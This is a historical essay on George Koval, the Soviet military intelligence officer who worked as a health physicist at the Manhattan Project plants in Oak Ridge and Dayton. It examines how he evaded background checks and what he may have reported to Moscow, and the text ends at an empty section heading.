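# George Koval and Soviet Military Intelligence at the Atomic Bomb Plants of Oak Ridge and Dayton

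## The bomb's factories, its design laboratory and Soviet military intelligence

George Koval (1913–2006) was an American-born officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, who worked inside the U.S. atomic bomb project during the Second World War. He grew up in Iowa, moved with his family to the Soviet Union in 1932 and returned in 1940 as a GRU officer living under his own name. The U.S. Army drafted him in 1943. In August 1944 it sent him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, and in June 1945 to Dayton, Ohio, where it purified polonium, a scarce and highly radioactive element that the first bombs needed. In both places he worked in health physics, measuring radiation and protecting workers from it. He went back to Moscow in 1948. The wider public heard of him only after November 2007, when President Vladimir Putin posthumously made him a Hero of the Russian Federation,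 as Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* recounts. The case matters because the best-known atomic spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave away the bomb's design, while Koval worked in the plants that made its materials. J. E. Leonardson, an intelligence analyst writing under a pen name, reviewed Ann Hagedorn's biography of Koval for a CIA (2021) journal and saw "little doubt" that he was a successful collector of secrets. American records establish where he served, but what he reported is less certain because Hagedorn's account of it draws on GRU documents and histories that outsiders cannot check.

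### A project made mostly of factories

The U.S. Army ran the Manhattan Project, the American, British and Canadian program that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers took charge of it in 1942, and the Army's part was called the Manhattan Engineer District, or the District. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Oak Ridge produced enriched uranium for them, and Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium. The project also had many smaller sites, including Dayton. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) cites an estimate of more than 200 sites in total, including universities and private contractors.

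In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put the number of contractor employees at 125,310 at the peak in June 1944. Soldiers bring the total close to 130,000. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. Turnover was high, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by the end of the war. Among those who ran the Oak Ridge plants, as opposed to building them, turnover averaged 6.6 percent a month, so the plants had to find and vet replacements for roughly one worker in fifteen every month. Skilled people were especially hard to get. The Army supplied some of them, and the number of soldiers on the project rose from about 1,800 to 5,600 in the year after the peak.

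Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, using figures from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, puts the project's spending through December 1945 at $1.89 billion.

| Site | Main work | Cost through 1945 ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all parts | Enriched uranium | 1,188 | 62.9% |
| – K-25 plant | Gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27.1% |
| – Y-12 plant | Electromagnetic separation | 478 | 25.3% |
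| – Clinton Laboratories | Experimental reactor and research | 27 | 1.4% |
| Hanford | Plutonium | 390 | 20.6% |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | 74 | 3.9% |
| Everything else | Raw materials, research, overhead, heavy water | 237 | 12.5% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, or some 21 dollars for every dollar that went to Los Alamos. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) concludes from these figures that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945, saying that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein draws a comparison with Germany, whose physicists had gaps and errors in their understanding but were not hopelessly behind. Germany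 never came close to an industrial program.

However, cost is only a rough guide to where the secrets lay. Nearly three-quarters of the money went into building and equipping the sites, whereas a spy could take away knowledge of how the factories worked.

### Two bombs and the part that started them

Both wartime bombs worked by fission. A neutron splits a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more atoms. If enough of the right material comes together fast enough, this chain reaction causes an explosion.

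The uranium bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. It behaves chemically like the rest, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate it. The Oak Ridge plants were so big because they had to sort atoms repeatedly by a very slight difference in weight. The bomb itself was comparatively simple, with a gun that fired one piece of enriched uranium into another. It destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945.

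Plutonium is made in a reactor, where uranium absorbs neutrons and a little of it turns into plutonium. Chemists then separate the plutonium from the intensely radioactive material around it. Oak Ridge had an experimental reactor for this, and Hanford had the full-size ones. In 1944 Los Alamos learned that reactor-made plutonium contained too much of an isotope that gives off stray neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, those neutrons would set off the reaction before the pieces of plutonium had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory therefore turned to implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides at once. The Army tested a device of this type in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and dropped a bomb of the same type on Nagasaki on August 9. A property of the plants' plutonium had ruled out one bomb design, so the laboratory could not do its work without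 knowing what the plants were making.

An implosion bomb needs its first neutrons at the right instant. The bomb fizzles if the chain reaction begins too early, and if it begins too late, the compressed plutonium has already started to expand. The initiator, a small part code-named "urchin" in the plutonium bomb, supplied a burst of neutrons at that instant. It depended on polonium-210 because polonium emits many alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of certain light elements. Polonium also emits very little of the more penetrating radiation that would have released neutrons at the wrong time.

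However, polonium loses half its activity in about 138 days, and only about a sixth remains after a year. Initiators therefore needed regular replacement, and a country that wanted a stock of such bombs needed a continuous supply of polonium. The American supply came from the Oak Ridge reactor, which turned bismuth into polonium, and chemists at Dayton then extracted and purified it. Koval was thus posted to two sites that handled successive steps in making polonium, though Oak Ridge also did much other work.

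### Clearance and need to know

Two separate barriers limited workers' access to the project's secrets. One was the security clearance, a decision to trust a person with classified information after a background check. The fullest official account of the system is the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. According to this history, security staff followed a routine procedure for employees and investigated further when the first results looked worrying or incomplete. Typical cases were people who had recently arrived from abroad, particularly from countries under Axis control. The further investigation could cover a person's years abroad only if investigators knew about them.

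The volume of requests and the hurry to build the bomb made thorough background checks harder. By 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month for name checks, according to Wellerstein, and the bomb project was only one of many sources. Groves also openly accepted some risk. He put speed first and held that security officers should weigh the danger a person posed against what that person could do for the bomb. In July 1943 he ordered clearance for Oppenheimer, although an Army counterintelligence chief had suggested replacing him as one option because of his Communist associations. Koval's post at Oak Ridge carried a top-secret clearance, according to FBI files cited by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

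The other barrier was compartmentalization, which Groves called "the very heart of security." District regulations allowed a person classified information only if the job required it, and only as much as the job required. A clearance admitted someone to the work but, like rank, gave no right to know what went on in the next building.

The District also broke up plant blueprints and distributed the pieces so that no one person could see much of the whole. It told commercial firms not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and it told plant managers to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Most workers did not know exactly what their own plant produced. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, officials gave employees a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product.

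Many scientists hated the system. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had pressed for the project, told Congress after the war that the system had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, a critic's estimate that cannot be tested. Los Alamos won a partial exemption. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a weekly colloquium where the laboratory's scientists, but not its technicians, could discuss one another's work. Even there, Groves forbade talk of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed such information. A spy at Los Alamos could therefore learn a great deal about the weapon but, if people kept to the rules, rather little about the plants.

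The weak point of giving people only the information their work required was that some jobs, especially those that took a person from building to building, required a lot. According to Leonardson's account in the CIA journal, Koval's job gave him access throughout the Oak Ridge complex. Counterintelligence had meanwhile found spies elsewhere. Every case of Soviet espionage that the National Counterintelligence Center recounts took place at a laboratory in Berkeley, Chicago or Los Alamos, rather than at a production plant.

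### Design knowledge and production knowledge

Design knowledge here means knowledge of how the finished product fits together and why it works. Fuchs passed on design knowledge when he described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contacts. Production knowledge covers how, where and how fast people make the materials or parts.

Uranium enrichment is a good example of production knowledge. When the Army took over, nobody knew which method of separating uranium would work on a large scale, and the project eventually built plants at Oak Ridge for three. In September 1945 it shut the thermal diffusion plant and the first-stage units of the electromagnetic plant because neither could compete with gaseous diffusion. The United States had paid for all three methods to learn this, but a rival who knew the result could fund just one from the start, without understanding any more physics.

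Production rates are useful military intelligence in their own right. Groves expected another bomb to be ready by August 19, 1945, three more in September and three in October. Anyone who knew how much plutonium and polonium the plants shipped could have made a similar forecast and judged how many bombs the United States could threaten to use.

The government guarded this kind of knowledge longer than it guarded the basic science. Days after Hiroshima it published the Smyth Report, an official technical history of the project that was full of physics. Wellerstein explains that there was little point in hiding this physics because physicists around the world already knew most of it. Official accounts silently left out the hard part, which was the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants.

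The two kinds of knowledge overlap somewhat. Someone who knew only that the bomb project needed large amounts of polonium already had a strong hint about how the bomb's chain reaction started. Production knowledge was also not enough by itself, because the Soviet Union still had to build the factories, whatever its spies delivered. Wellerstein has seen estimates that it used about 600,000 people to make its first bomb, a workforce on the American scale.

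### The GRU and the NKVD

Two rival Soviet services spied on the Manhattan Project and told each other little. One was the GRU, the military's intelligence arm. The other was the NKVD, the state security service that preceded the KGB. The NKVD ran most of the atomic spies now known, including Fuchs after the GRU handed him over. The historian John Earl Haynes gives an example of the two services' secrecy in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview*, recorded in 2017. For several years the NKVD tried to recruit Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who worked on gaseous diffusion at Columbia University, and could not understand why such an ardent communist kept turning it down. The GRU had already recruited him and told him to refuse all other contacts.

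Haynes says both services had targeted American industry well before the war so that Soviet factories would not have to reinvent what Western ones already had. The NKVD showed the same preference for practical knowledge in 1943, when Boris Podolsky, a distinguished theoretical physicist outside the project, offered his help at the Soviet embassy. It met him several times and lost interest. According to Haynes, Moscow had good theorists of its own and wanted people who were working on turning theory into a bomb. This is one historian's reading of the NKVD, and the GRU may have judged such offers differently, but a trained chemist inside a production plant closely matches the kind of source Haynes describes.

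The division between the services also affects what outsiders can know. Intercepted Soviet cables later helped to implicate several NKVD spies, including Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, and gave historians evidence that Moscow had never meant them to see. Historians rely mainly on the GRU itself for information about what Koval sent.

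## How Koval entered the U.S. Army and the bomb project, 1940–1944

Koval reached the bomb project mostly through American institutions, including a draft board, the Army and a city college, so much of his path is on record. The evidence for his years in the Soviet Union is thinner and consists largely of letters he wrote near the end of his life, his relatives' memories and Russian histories.

### From Iowa to the GRU

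Abram Koval, a carpenter, emigrated in 1910 from a small town near Minsk and settled in Sioux City, Iowa. He and his wife Ethel, both socialists, had left to escape the anti-Semitism of the Russian Empire. Abram became secretary of the local branch of ICOR, an American communist organization that promoted Jewish settlement in the Soviet Union. Their son George, born on Christmas Day 1913, finished high school at 15 and studied electrical engineering at the University of Iowa for two and a half years.

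George was open about his politics. He attended a communist youth conference in Chicago in 1930, according to The Times of Israel's *How a Jewish Manhattan Project scientist quietly helped the Soviets*, an interview with his biographer, Hagedorn. In 1931, when he was 17, the authorities arrested him for allegedly inciting a raid on the office of the county official in charge of poor relief.

The Depression hurt the family's finances, and in 1932 Abram took his wife and three sons to Birobidzhan, the center of the Soviet Union's Jewish Autonomous Region, near the Chinese border. They traveled on one family passport in Abram's name, which is why the State Department never noticed George's departure, according to The Federalist's *The Spy Who Got Away With Stealing America’s Nuclear Secrets* (2021), a review of Hagedorn's book. Some Americans did know about the move, because Paul Novick, who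 edited a communist Yiddish daily in New York, visited the Kovals in 1936 and presented them to his readers as a success story.

Koval worked on a collective farm, improved his Russian and in 1934 won a place at the Mendeleev Institute of Chemical Technology in Moscow. He married a fellow student, Lyudmila Ivanova, took Soviet citizenship and graduated with honors in 1939. The GRU recruited him around this time, though exactly how and when is unclear. Koval later wrote to Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who had served with him in the Army, that his Soviet draft call in 1939 was meant "to cover up my disappearance from Moscow," according to Smithsonian Magazine.

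Koval may not have had much choice about becoming a spy. Weiss, in *The Soviet spy who stole atomic secrets in Dayton*, reports Hagedorn's finding that someone who shared an apartment with Koval and his wife had informed on them to the government in late 1938 or early 1939. Hagedorn thinks that if Koval did have a choice, he became a spy to protect his family, because the state would look after a GRU officer's relatives. His wife and parents stayed in the Soviet Union for the eight years he was away, which would have worried an American security officer because it gave Moscow leverage over him whatever he believed.

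### New York, 1940–1943

Koval told Kramish that he entered the United States at San Francisco in October 1940. He had crossed on a small tanker and "just walked out through the control point" with the captain and the captain's wife and daughter. Leonardson, the CIA reviewer, dates the arrival to September, and Koval, writing about sixty years later, could easily have been wrong by a month. If his account of the control point is right, there was probably no record of his return after eight years abroad.

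Koval had reached New York by January 2, 1941, when he registered for the draft under his own name from an address in the Bronx. *A Spy's Path* (2007), a newspaper article, reports that he first worked under a false name, and that the GRU then took the risk of having him use his real one. Leonardson mentions no false name. If Koval did use one, the date of his draft registration means he did so for four months at most.

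Koval's cover was a job at the Raven Electric Company, which had two offices in Manhattan and supplied General Electric and other firms. Benjamin Lassen, his GRU handler, had set it up. Kramish believed Koval was deputy head of the GRU's New York station. His assignment at this stage was chemical weapons and, by Leonardson's account, biological weapons as well. The assignment suited a chemist and did not involve atomic bombs.

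In the fall of 1941 Koval enrolled in chemistry classes through Columbia University's extension program. Columbia was then a center of atomic physics, and Moscow already knew that the United States had begun atomic research. Hagedorn believes Koval enrolled to get to know the chairman of the chemistry department, who worked closely with his counterpart in physics. His enrollment is the earliest sign that the GRU may have wanted him near atomic science. The classes also gave him some recent chemistry training that he could admit to.

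Raven got Koval a one-year draft deferment, starting in February 1942, because of his job. The Russian historian Vladimir Lota, who referred to Koval by his code name when he wrote about him in 2002, says Koval's handlers wanted him to stay a civilian because they thought a soldier would be less likely to collect secrets about chemical weapons. Hagedorn suspects that Koval expected Moscow to call him home before the Army could take him. Moscow left him in New York, the deferment ran out, and the Army inducted him on February 4, 1943.

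### The Army's search for technical soldiers

After basic training at Fort Dix, New Jersey, Koval went to a specialized training and reassignment unit at the Citadel, a military college in South Carolina. According to Weiss, he scored 152 on the Army's classification test, which was scaled so that an average recruit would score about 100. On August 11, 1943, he entered the Army Specialized Training Program, created the previous December to send able enlisted men to college for a technical education. Hagedorn told The Times of Israel that the Army missed his Moscow degree but noted that he had studied chemistry at Columbia.

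The program assigned him to electrical engineering at the City College of New York, which put him back in the city where his handler worked. His classmates admired him but noticed that he was about ten years older than they were, never seemed to do homework, and would not talk about politics. He told people he was a native New Yorker, although Stewart Bloom, a fellow trainee, thought he sounded as if he came straight from Iowa. Kramish remembered him smoking cigarettes down to the last fraction of an inch, a habit Kramish recognized as Eastern European only after visiting Europe years later. The classmates told these stories long after they had learned or guessed that Koval was a spy, when small peculiarities are easy to recall. None of these peculiarities would have given them much reason to report a popular soldier in 1943.

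By early 1944 the Army wanted infantrymen more than students, so it dissolved the program and sent most of the trainees to combat units. Koval, Kramish and about a dozen others from City College went instead to the Special Engineer Detachment (SED), the unit through which the Army assigned soldiers with technical training to the Manhattan Project.

The bomb project badly needed scientists and technicians. The Manhattan District's own history of its personnel describes competing for them with other war programs, most of which, unlike the District, could tell recruits what the work was. The draft was also taking young specialists, and the District had to argue for each deferment individually. Demand grew quickly in 1944 as the plants went into operation. Contractors employed 33,907 people in operations and research in April 1944, 47,502 in August, when Koval was sent to Oak Ridge, and 61,449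 by December. The Navy lent the District specially qualified officers to fill some of the gaps, and 145 were on the project by July.

The SED was established on May 22, 1943, and its first roster had 334 enlisted men. According to the Nuclear Museum, it was originally meant to keep people who already worked on the project. If an essential technician was drafted, the Army could put him in uniform and send him back to his job. The District then expanded the SED to bring in soldiers who had never worked for it. Its recruiters found them with help from manufacturers, universities, the headquarters of the Army's college program, and a national register of scientists. By the time of Hiroshima, they had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical men. The District's authorization for enlisted men eventually reached 6,032.

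Koval was an obvious choice on paper, even without his degree from Moscow. He had studied chemistry at Columbia and engineering at City College. *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* (Spivey, 2025) reports that about 29 percent of the SED's soldiers held college degrees, so his apparent lack of one did not count much against him. His score of 152 on the Army test was well above the unit's average, which was 133 according to a Department of Energy history column about the Y-12 plant.

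The expansion created a security risk that the original scheme did not. A technician who returned to his old job in uniform had already worked on the project and had colleagues who could vouch for him. Koval came with an Army file whose account of his life before 1941 relied heavily on his own statements.

### What Koval told the Army

According to Leonardson, Koval mixed truth and lies in his induction papers. He told other lies to the men around him. The table compares his account with the truth and gives the simplest check that would have exposed each falsehood or omission. The checks are inferences from records and witnesses that later came to light.

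| Koval's account | The truth | Simplest check |
|---|---|---|
| His parents were dead (to the Army) | Both were living in Birobidzhan | Ask for death certificates, or ask old neighbors in Sioux City |
| He had held jobs in Iowa and New York during the missing years (to the Army) | He was on a Soviet farm, at college in Moscow and then in GRU training | Write to the employers he named |
| He had taken chemistry classes at Columbia, with no mention of Mendeleev (to the Army) | He had an honors degree from Moscow | No direct check in American records; the false jobs were the way in |
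| He did not mention living abroad | He had spent eight years in the Soviet Union and become a citizen | Search passport files under his father's name |
| He did not mention politics | He had been an active young communist with an arrest in 1931 | Ask the police or courts in Iowa |
| He was a native New Yorker and an only child (to colleagues) | He was born in Sioux City and had two brothers | Look up his birth and school records |
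| He was unmarried (to colleagues) | He had a wife in Moscow | No practical check in the United States |

Weiss writes that anyone in the government who suspected Koval could have pieced together his secret "with little difficulty." This overstates how easily an investigator could have discovered his degree, marriage and GRU training, because the proof of all three was in Moscow. But a letter to one of the invented employers would have shown that Koval had lied to the Army about where he had been, and that would surely have been enough to start one of the District's fuller investigations. A visit to Sioux City would have worked too. When the FBI asked about him in the 1950s, former neighbors remembered that he had talked openly about his communism.

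### Why the check missed him

Leonardson says Koval received no more than "the most cursory background check." Historians and former colleagues have offered several explanations, some better supported than others.

The Soviet Union's status as an ally and American counterintelligence's focus on Germany do not fully explain why Koval went undetected, because the Manhattan District also knew about Soviet spying. The National Counterintelligence Center dates the first warning to February 1943, the month of Koval's induction, when counterintelligence agents learned that the Soviets were getting information from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. By April 1944 the FBI had also found a Soviet agent with contacts at the project's Chicago laboratory. The District worried about the Axis too, and tracked soldiers who had left the project to keep the Army from sending them anywhere the enemy might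 capture them, but it never uncovered any Axis espionage. The Army even drafted some of the Berkeley suspects to keep them away from the bomb, in harmless jobs under observation, while Koval's own military service was leading him to the project.

The trouble was more that investigators expected a different kind of Soviet spy. The Berkeley cases involved communists who worked at the laboratory and passed information through the local party to Soviet diplomats. Koval avoided the party and all other Soviet spies except his handler. Hagedorn argues that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, made the same mistake by assuming that every Soviet spy would belong to the American Communist Party.

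Kramish and others blame General Groves, who did not trust the FBI to check the project's scientists and preferred Army counterintelligence officers. Groves did want his own security system, but its field teams had access to FBI information, and it is not clear that the FBI would have done better in 1944. A name check finds only what is already on file. Much of what would have exposed Koval was in the memories of people in Iowa, and Army officers could have interviewed them just as well as FBI agents could.

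Urgency is a better explanation, because haste made the search into Koval's background too shallow to find anything. Jon Lellenberg, a retired Defense Department official, points to Oppenheimer's questionable connections and suggests that the project put talent ahead of a clean record. That reasoning does not fit Koval's case. Groves knew about Oppenheimer's connections when he cleared him, but nobody made such a decision about Koval because nobody had found anything to weigh.

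The security staff was also being reorganized. From January 1, 1944, the War Department made the Army's regional commands responsible for domestic counterintelligence and gave them files on individuals that the project's security officers considered essential. Groves responded by moving the project's counterintelligence group into the Manhattan District, which formed a new Intelligence and Security Division in February. The division drew 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the War Department and recruited many civilians. Koval was selected for the SED in the same half-year. There is no evidence that the reorganization affected his case, but security officers were unlikely to give a soldier with excellent test scores extra scrutiny at such a time.

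Koval's use of his real name probably helped him as well. A quick check would have found an American with a genuine birth certificate and school record, whereas a false identity might have failed. But his real name also connected him to old neighbors, an arrest and a family passport. The GRU was in effect relying on nobody going to Iowa to investigate, and in 1944 nobody did.

### Did the GRU place him?

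Some accounts credit the GRU with the posting. The Federalist's reviewer describes Koval as "carefully embedded" in the Manhattan Project and is clearly reluctant to call it a coincidence. Hagedorn acknowledges that others have suspected a clever GRU maneuver, but she thinks it far more likely that the Army's bureaucracy made a sensible decision about a soldier with the right skills. St. Louis Jewish Light's *How a Jewish spy infiltrated the U.S. atomic program* points out that she cannot say exactly how it happened. Robert S. Norris, a nuclear historian and Groves's biographer, writes that these events "could not have been planned by the Soviets or anyone" and calls the posting "a lucky hit for the GRU."

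Norris seems to be right. To plan the posting, the GRU would have had to get Koval into the Army's college program, keep him out of the infantry when the program closed, and have him chosen for the SED and then for Oak Ridge. It would have needed help inside the Army's personnel offices, probably more than once, and nobody has produced evidence of it. *A Spy's Path* heavily emphasizes Koval's training, but it too attributes his move toward the bomb project to chance.

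The deferment is stronger evidence, because handlers who wanted a man inside an Army project would probably not have spent a year keeping him out of the Army. Lota's explanation of their motives comes from the Russian side and is hard to verify. But it is easier to believe because it does not flatter the GRU. It implies that the agency tried to prevent Koval's induction, which turned out to be its greatest stroke of luck.

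The deferment may have made the posting possible. In February 1942 the Manhattan District, the SED and the Army's program for sending bright recruits to college did not yet exist. If the Army had drafted Koval then, he might well have been in an ordinary unit, perhaps overseas, by the time the District began looking for technical soldiers. The GRU delayed his entry by a year, so he joined the Army about two months after the college program began.

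A more modest version of the placement claim is harder to rule out. The GRU may have sent Koval to Columbia partly because of the atomic research there, and the Army took an interest in his Columbia chemistry. Koval could also have improved his chances by trying hard on the Army's test or by saying the right things to recruiters. No known document shows him trying to get into the bomb project, and he may not have known what the SED was for. Still, the GRU had made him the sort of recruit the Army would pick for technical work, even if the GRU could not choose which work he was given.

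Preparation mattered even more once Koval had been picked. Thousands of soldiers ended up at the project's sites, and at least one other, at Los Alamos, also gave secrets to the Soviets. Koval was a trained intelligence officer with a chemist's understanding of what he saw. He had a handler in New York whom he could visit on leave, and a network that could get material to Moscow. The GRU had set this up to collect intelligence on chemical weapons, but it worked equally well for the bomb project. Leonardson admires the GRU for preparing for opportunities that might not appear for years.

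Koval's success may owe less to the GRU's planning than that praise suggests. He is famous because his posting turned out to be so valuable. The GRU may have prepared other officers just as carefully and sent them abroad, only for them to spend the war somewhere useless. Without knowing how many there were, outsiders cannot tell how much of the result came from good planning and how much from the number of officers the GRU sent.

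## Koval at Oak Ridge, August 1944 to June 1945

Koval reached the Army's Oak Ridge reservation, officially the Clinton Engineer Works, in August 1944 and left for Dayton on June 27, 1945. The three plants most relevant to his case, code-named Y-12, K-25 and X-10, stood miles apart, and a different contractor ran each.

### What the plants made

Y-12 and K-25 both enriched uranium. At Y-12, machines gave uranium atoms an electric charge and shot them through a strong magnetic field. The field bent the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more, so the two kinds of uranium landed in different collectors. K-25 pumped uranium hexafluoride gas through thousands of porous metal barriers, which the lighter molecules passed through a little more readily. Crews were still finishing K-25 when Koval arrived, and it began enriching uranium early in 1945. By that spring the District was running the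 plants in series, with Y-12 doing the last steps of enrichment and sending the product to Los Alamos.

Many of Y-12's operators sat at panels and turned knobs to keep needles in the right range, without knowing that the machines were processing uranium.

The University of Chicago operated X-10, the reactor site, as part of its own plutonium project, but the District called it Clinton Laboratories for security reasons, according to the Manhattan District's official history of the laboratory. The reactor was a 24-foot cube of graphite with 1,260 channels for uranium slugs, behind seven feet of concrete. Workers loaded fresh slugs at the front, which pushed irradiated ones out the back into water. A pilot plant next door then extracted the plutonium. The process was so radioactive that operators ran it from a control room behind thick concrete.

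X-10 had about 1,300 staff at the end of 1944, far fewer than the uranium plants, but it was the best place at Oak Ridge to learn how the United States made plutonium because it served as the pilot for Hanford. Its staff tested Hanford's shielding and materials, trained some of its operators, and ran the separation process under Hanford conditions. The final tests of that process took place in August and November 1944, during Koval's first months. That fall, Hanford's first reactor lost power soon after it started because xenon, a fission product, was absorbing neutrons. The problem required intensive study before Hanford could run normally. Nobody credits Koval with reporting it, but he might well have heard of it through his work as a chemist there.

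X-10 made plutonium until December 1, 1944, when the project had enough for its experiments. The reactor then produced other radioactive materials, including polonium.

The official history also records that staff at X-10 went through a strict intelligence and security check. The laboratory was short of qualified people and took in 113 men from the SED. If Koval had such a check, it did not uncover the false jobs in his Army papers.

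### Why health physics crossed the boundaries

Health physics was a new occupation in 1944. According to Hagedorn's biography, as cited in Leonardson's *Review Sleeper Agent* (CIA, 2021), health physicists measured how much radiation workers could tolerate, shielded them from it, invented instruments and ran chemical tests.

Even under compartmentalization, this job required a good deal of information, because a health physicist had to go wherever radioactive material might escape. Few other jobs gave a soldier an everyday reason to visit so many places. *A Spy's Path* describes Koval driving from building to building to make sure radiation did not harm workers.

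He also had to know what the material was. Uranium, plutonium and polonium all give off alpha particles, which cannot penetrate skin but do great harm if the source is inhaled or swallowed. Irradiated slugs give off gamma rays, which can pass through the body from outside. The two dangers require different instruments and limits, so a surveyor who believed a cover story about the material could get someone killed.

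The Manhattan District's *General Medical Program*, the official medical history, lists the methods used across the project, including film badges, pencil-sized ionization chambers, dust sampling, and tests of blood, urine and breath. It also lists tests for fluorine and phosgene. Both would have been informative to a chemist, since fluorine suggests the gas used in K-25, and phosgene was a by-product of the chemistry that prepared uranium for Y-12.

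Karl Morgan, who came to Oak Ridge in 1943 and led its health physicists for decades, said in DOE's oral history *Health Physicist Karl Z. Morgan, Ph.D* that workmen would not start a job, dig a trench or go near a pipe without a surveyor there with his instruments. Morgan was speaking proudly of his whole career there, so his account may not describe 1944 exactly. But if it is roughly right, health physicists were often present when crews opened equipment that most employees only saw closed.

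Koval also had close working relationships with the scientists, according to Leonardson. The Times of Israel's *He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance*, an interview with Hagedorn, mentions papers that Koval wrote on safety techniques. One that survives is *Determination of particulate air-borne long-lived activity* (1947), a seven-page report from Clinton Laboratories that he seems to have finished in June 1945, the month he left.

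The title refers to the problem of distinguishing a plant's radioactive dust from natural radioactivity. Ordinary air contains radon, whose decay products cling to dust, so even a filter that has collected dust from safe air is radioactive. Most of that natural activity fades within hours or days, but uranium or plutonium dust stays radioactive far longer. Health physicists can measure the same filter twice, some time apart, to work out how much of the first reading came from the plant. Someone who did this regularly would learn which buildings handled which materials, and where they leaked.

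Koval's report is valuable evidence because it does not rely on the GRU or on anyone's memory. It places him at X-10 and shows that he did technical work there as well as carrying a radiation counter. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission issued it in 1947, when he was studying in New York and was still a Soviet officer.

### Kramish's recollections

The broadest claim about Koval's access comes from Arnold Kramish, his fellow soldier from City College. In 2007, *A Spy's Path* quoted Kramish as saying that Koval "had access to everything" and had his own jeep when very few of the soldiers did. Kramish also told Smithsonian Magazine that Koval was one of very few people with access to the entire program.

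Kramish knew Koval well and saw him often at Oak Ridge, but they worked in different laboratories. In August 1944, the month Koval arrived, the Army transferred Kramish to Philadelphia, where an accident injured him and killed two of his co-workers. He later returned to Oak Ridge before moving to Los Alamos, so he watched Koval at work for only part of Koval's ten months at Oak Ridge.

Kramish was also remembering events of more than sixty years earlier, and he had learned a lot about Koval since. An FBI interview in the 1950s led him to conclude that Koval was a spy. From 2000 the two men corresponded for about five years. Kramish then took the Russian award as proof of Koval's importance, saying that nobody gets a medal from the president of Russia for nothing. By 2007 he could hardly have separated what he saw in 1944 from what he had since worked out or heard.

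The jeep is easy to believe, because a young soldier without one would notice and remember it, and because Koval's job involved driving around a large reservation. Hagedorn also mentions it, though she may have got it from Kramish. Kramish's claim about "everything" is less reliable. He could see that Koval came and went freely, but he had no way of knowing which areas Koval could not enter.

Koval may not have had free access to all three plants. His one surviving report is from X-10. The project had several health physics groups, and separate companies ran Y-12 and K-25, so a man from X-10 may have needed a particular reason to go there. However, FBI files confirm his top-secret clearance, and Leonardson, following Hagedorn, writes that he had access throughout the complex. It seems safe to say that Koval knew X-10 well and visited at least some of the other plants, but it is uncertain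 how often he went and how far inside he got.

A person could also enter a building without learning its most valuable secrets. The barriers were the hardest part of K-25 to make, and a factory in Illinois made them. A visitor to the plant would have seen pipes, pumps and sealed tanks. The Soviets had another source on K-25, an engineer at Kellex, the firm that designed the plant.

### What Koval reported

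Lota, whose 2002 book drew on GRU files, is the main source for what Koval sent from Oak Ridge. By Lota's account, Koval reported the site's location and purpose and described its three sectors, meaning Y-12, K-25 and X-10. He also reported that the site's product went to Los Alamos and that X-10 was making polonium. Lota says that tracking this polonium was part of Koval's assignment.

Other Russian statements go further. The Federalist quotes a GRU historian who wrote that everything happening in Oak Ridge's sectors "was known to the Soviet side from Agent Delmar," Koval's code name. The Kremlin's 2007 press release, quoted in *Celebrating Russia's Most Famous Atomic Spy*, lists descriptions of the sites, their areas of work, and the processes and volumes in which they produced materials. Hagedorn, citing GRU documents and histories, adds plant layouts and methods for producing plutonium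 and polonium.

All of this comes from the service that ran Koval, which kept the files, chose who could use them and had an interest in his reputation. HistoryNet's *American Who Infiltrated the Manhattan Project for the Soviets Honored in Russia*, a March 2008 magazine article, puts his reports at about a hundred pages. David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, told the magazine that he had found no trace of them in seven published volumes of documents on the Soviet project.

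Without the original reports, an outsider can at best judge how easily Koval could have known each thing. The site's purpose and its division into sectors would have been obvious to him within weeks. A chemist at X-10 could also have described the plutonium process in some detail. In August 1945, the Smyth Report publicly explained what Oak Ridge was and how its plants worked in principle. A description of the site was therefore much more valuable in late 1944 than a year later, but the published accounts do not date most of Koval's reports from Oak Ridge.

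Production volumes would have been harder to learn. The District guarded these figures so closely that it put them in a separate top-secret appendix to its own secret history of Clinton Laboratories. Health physics offered one possible way to work them out. Radioactivity is usually measured in curies. One curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second, which for pure polonium-210 corresponds to about 0.22 milligrams, so anyone who knew how many curies of polonium a batch contained could calculate the polonium's weight.

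Koval could not have measured the polonium in a slug of irradiated bismuth by holding a counter to it, because polonium emits almost only alpha particles, which the metal would have stopped. He would have needed laboratory results, shipping papers or a talkative colleague, any of which he could have had in his position. Still, the claim that he sent production figures from Oak Ridge depends more on Russian accounts than the claim that he described the site does.

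### Faraday, Clyde and the route to Moscow

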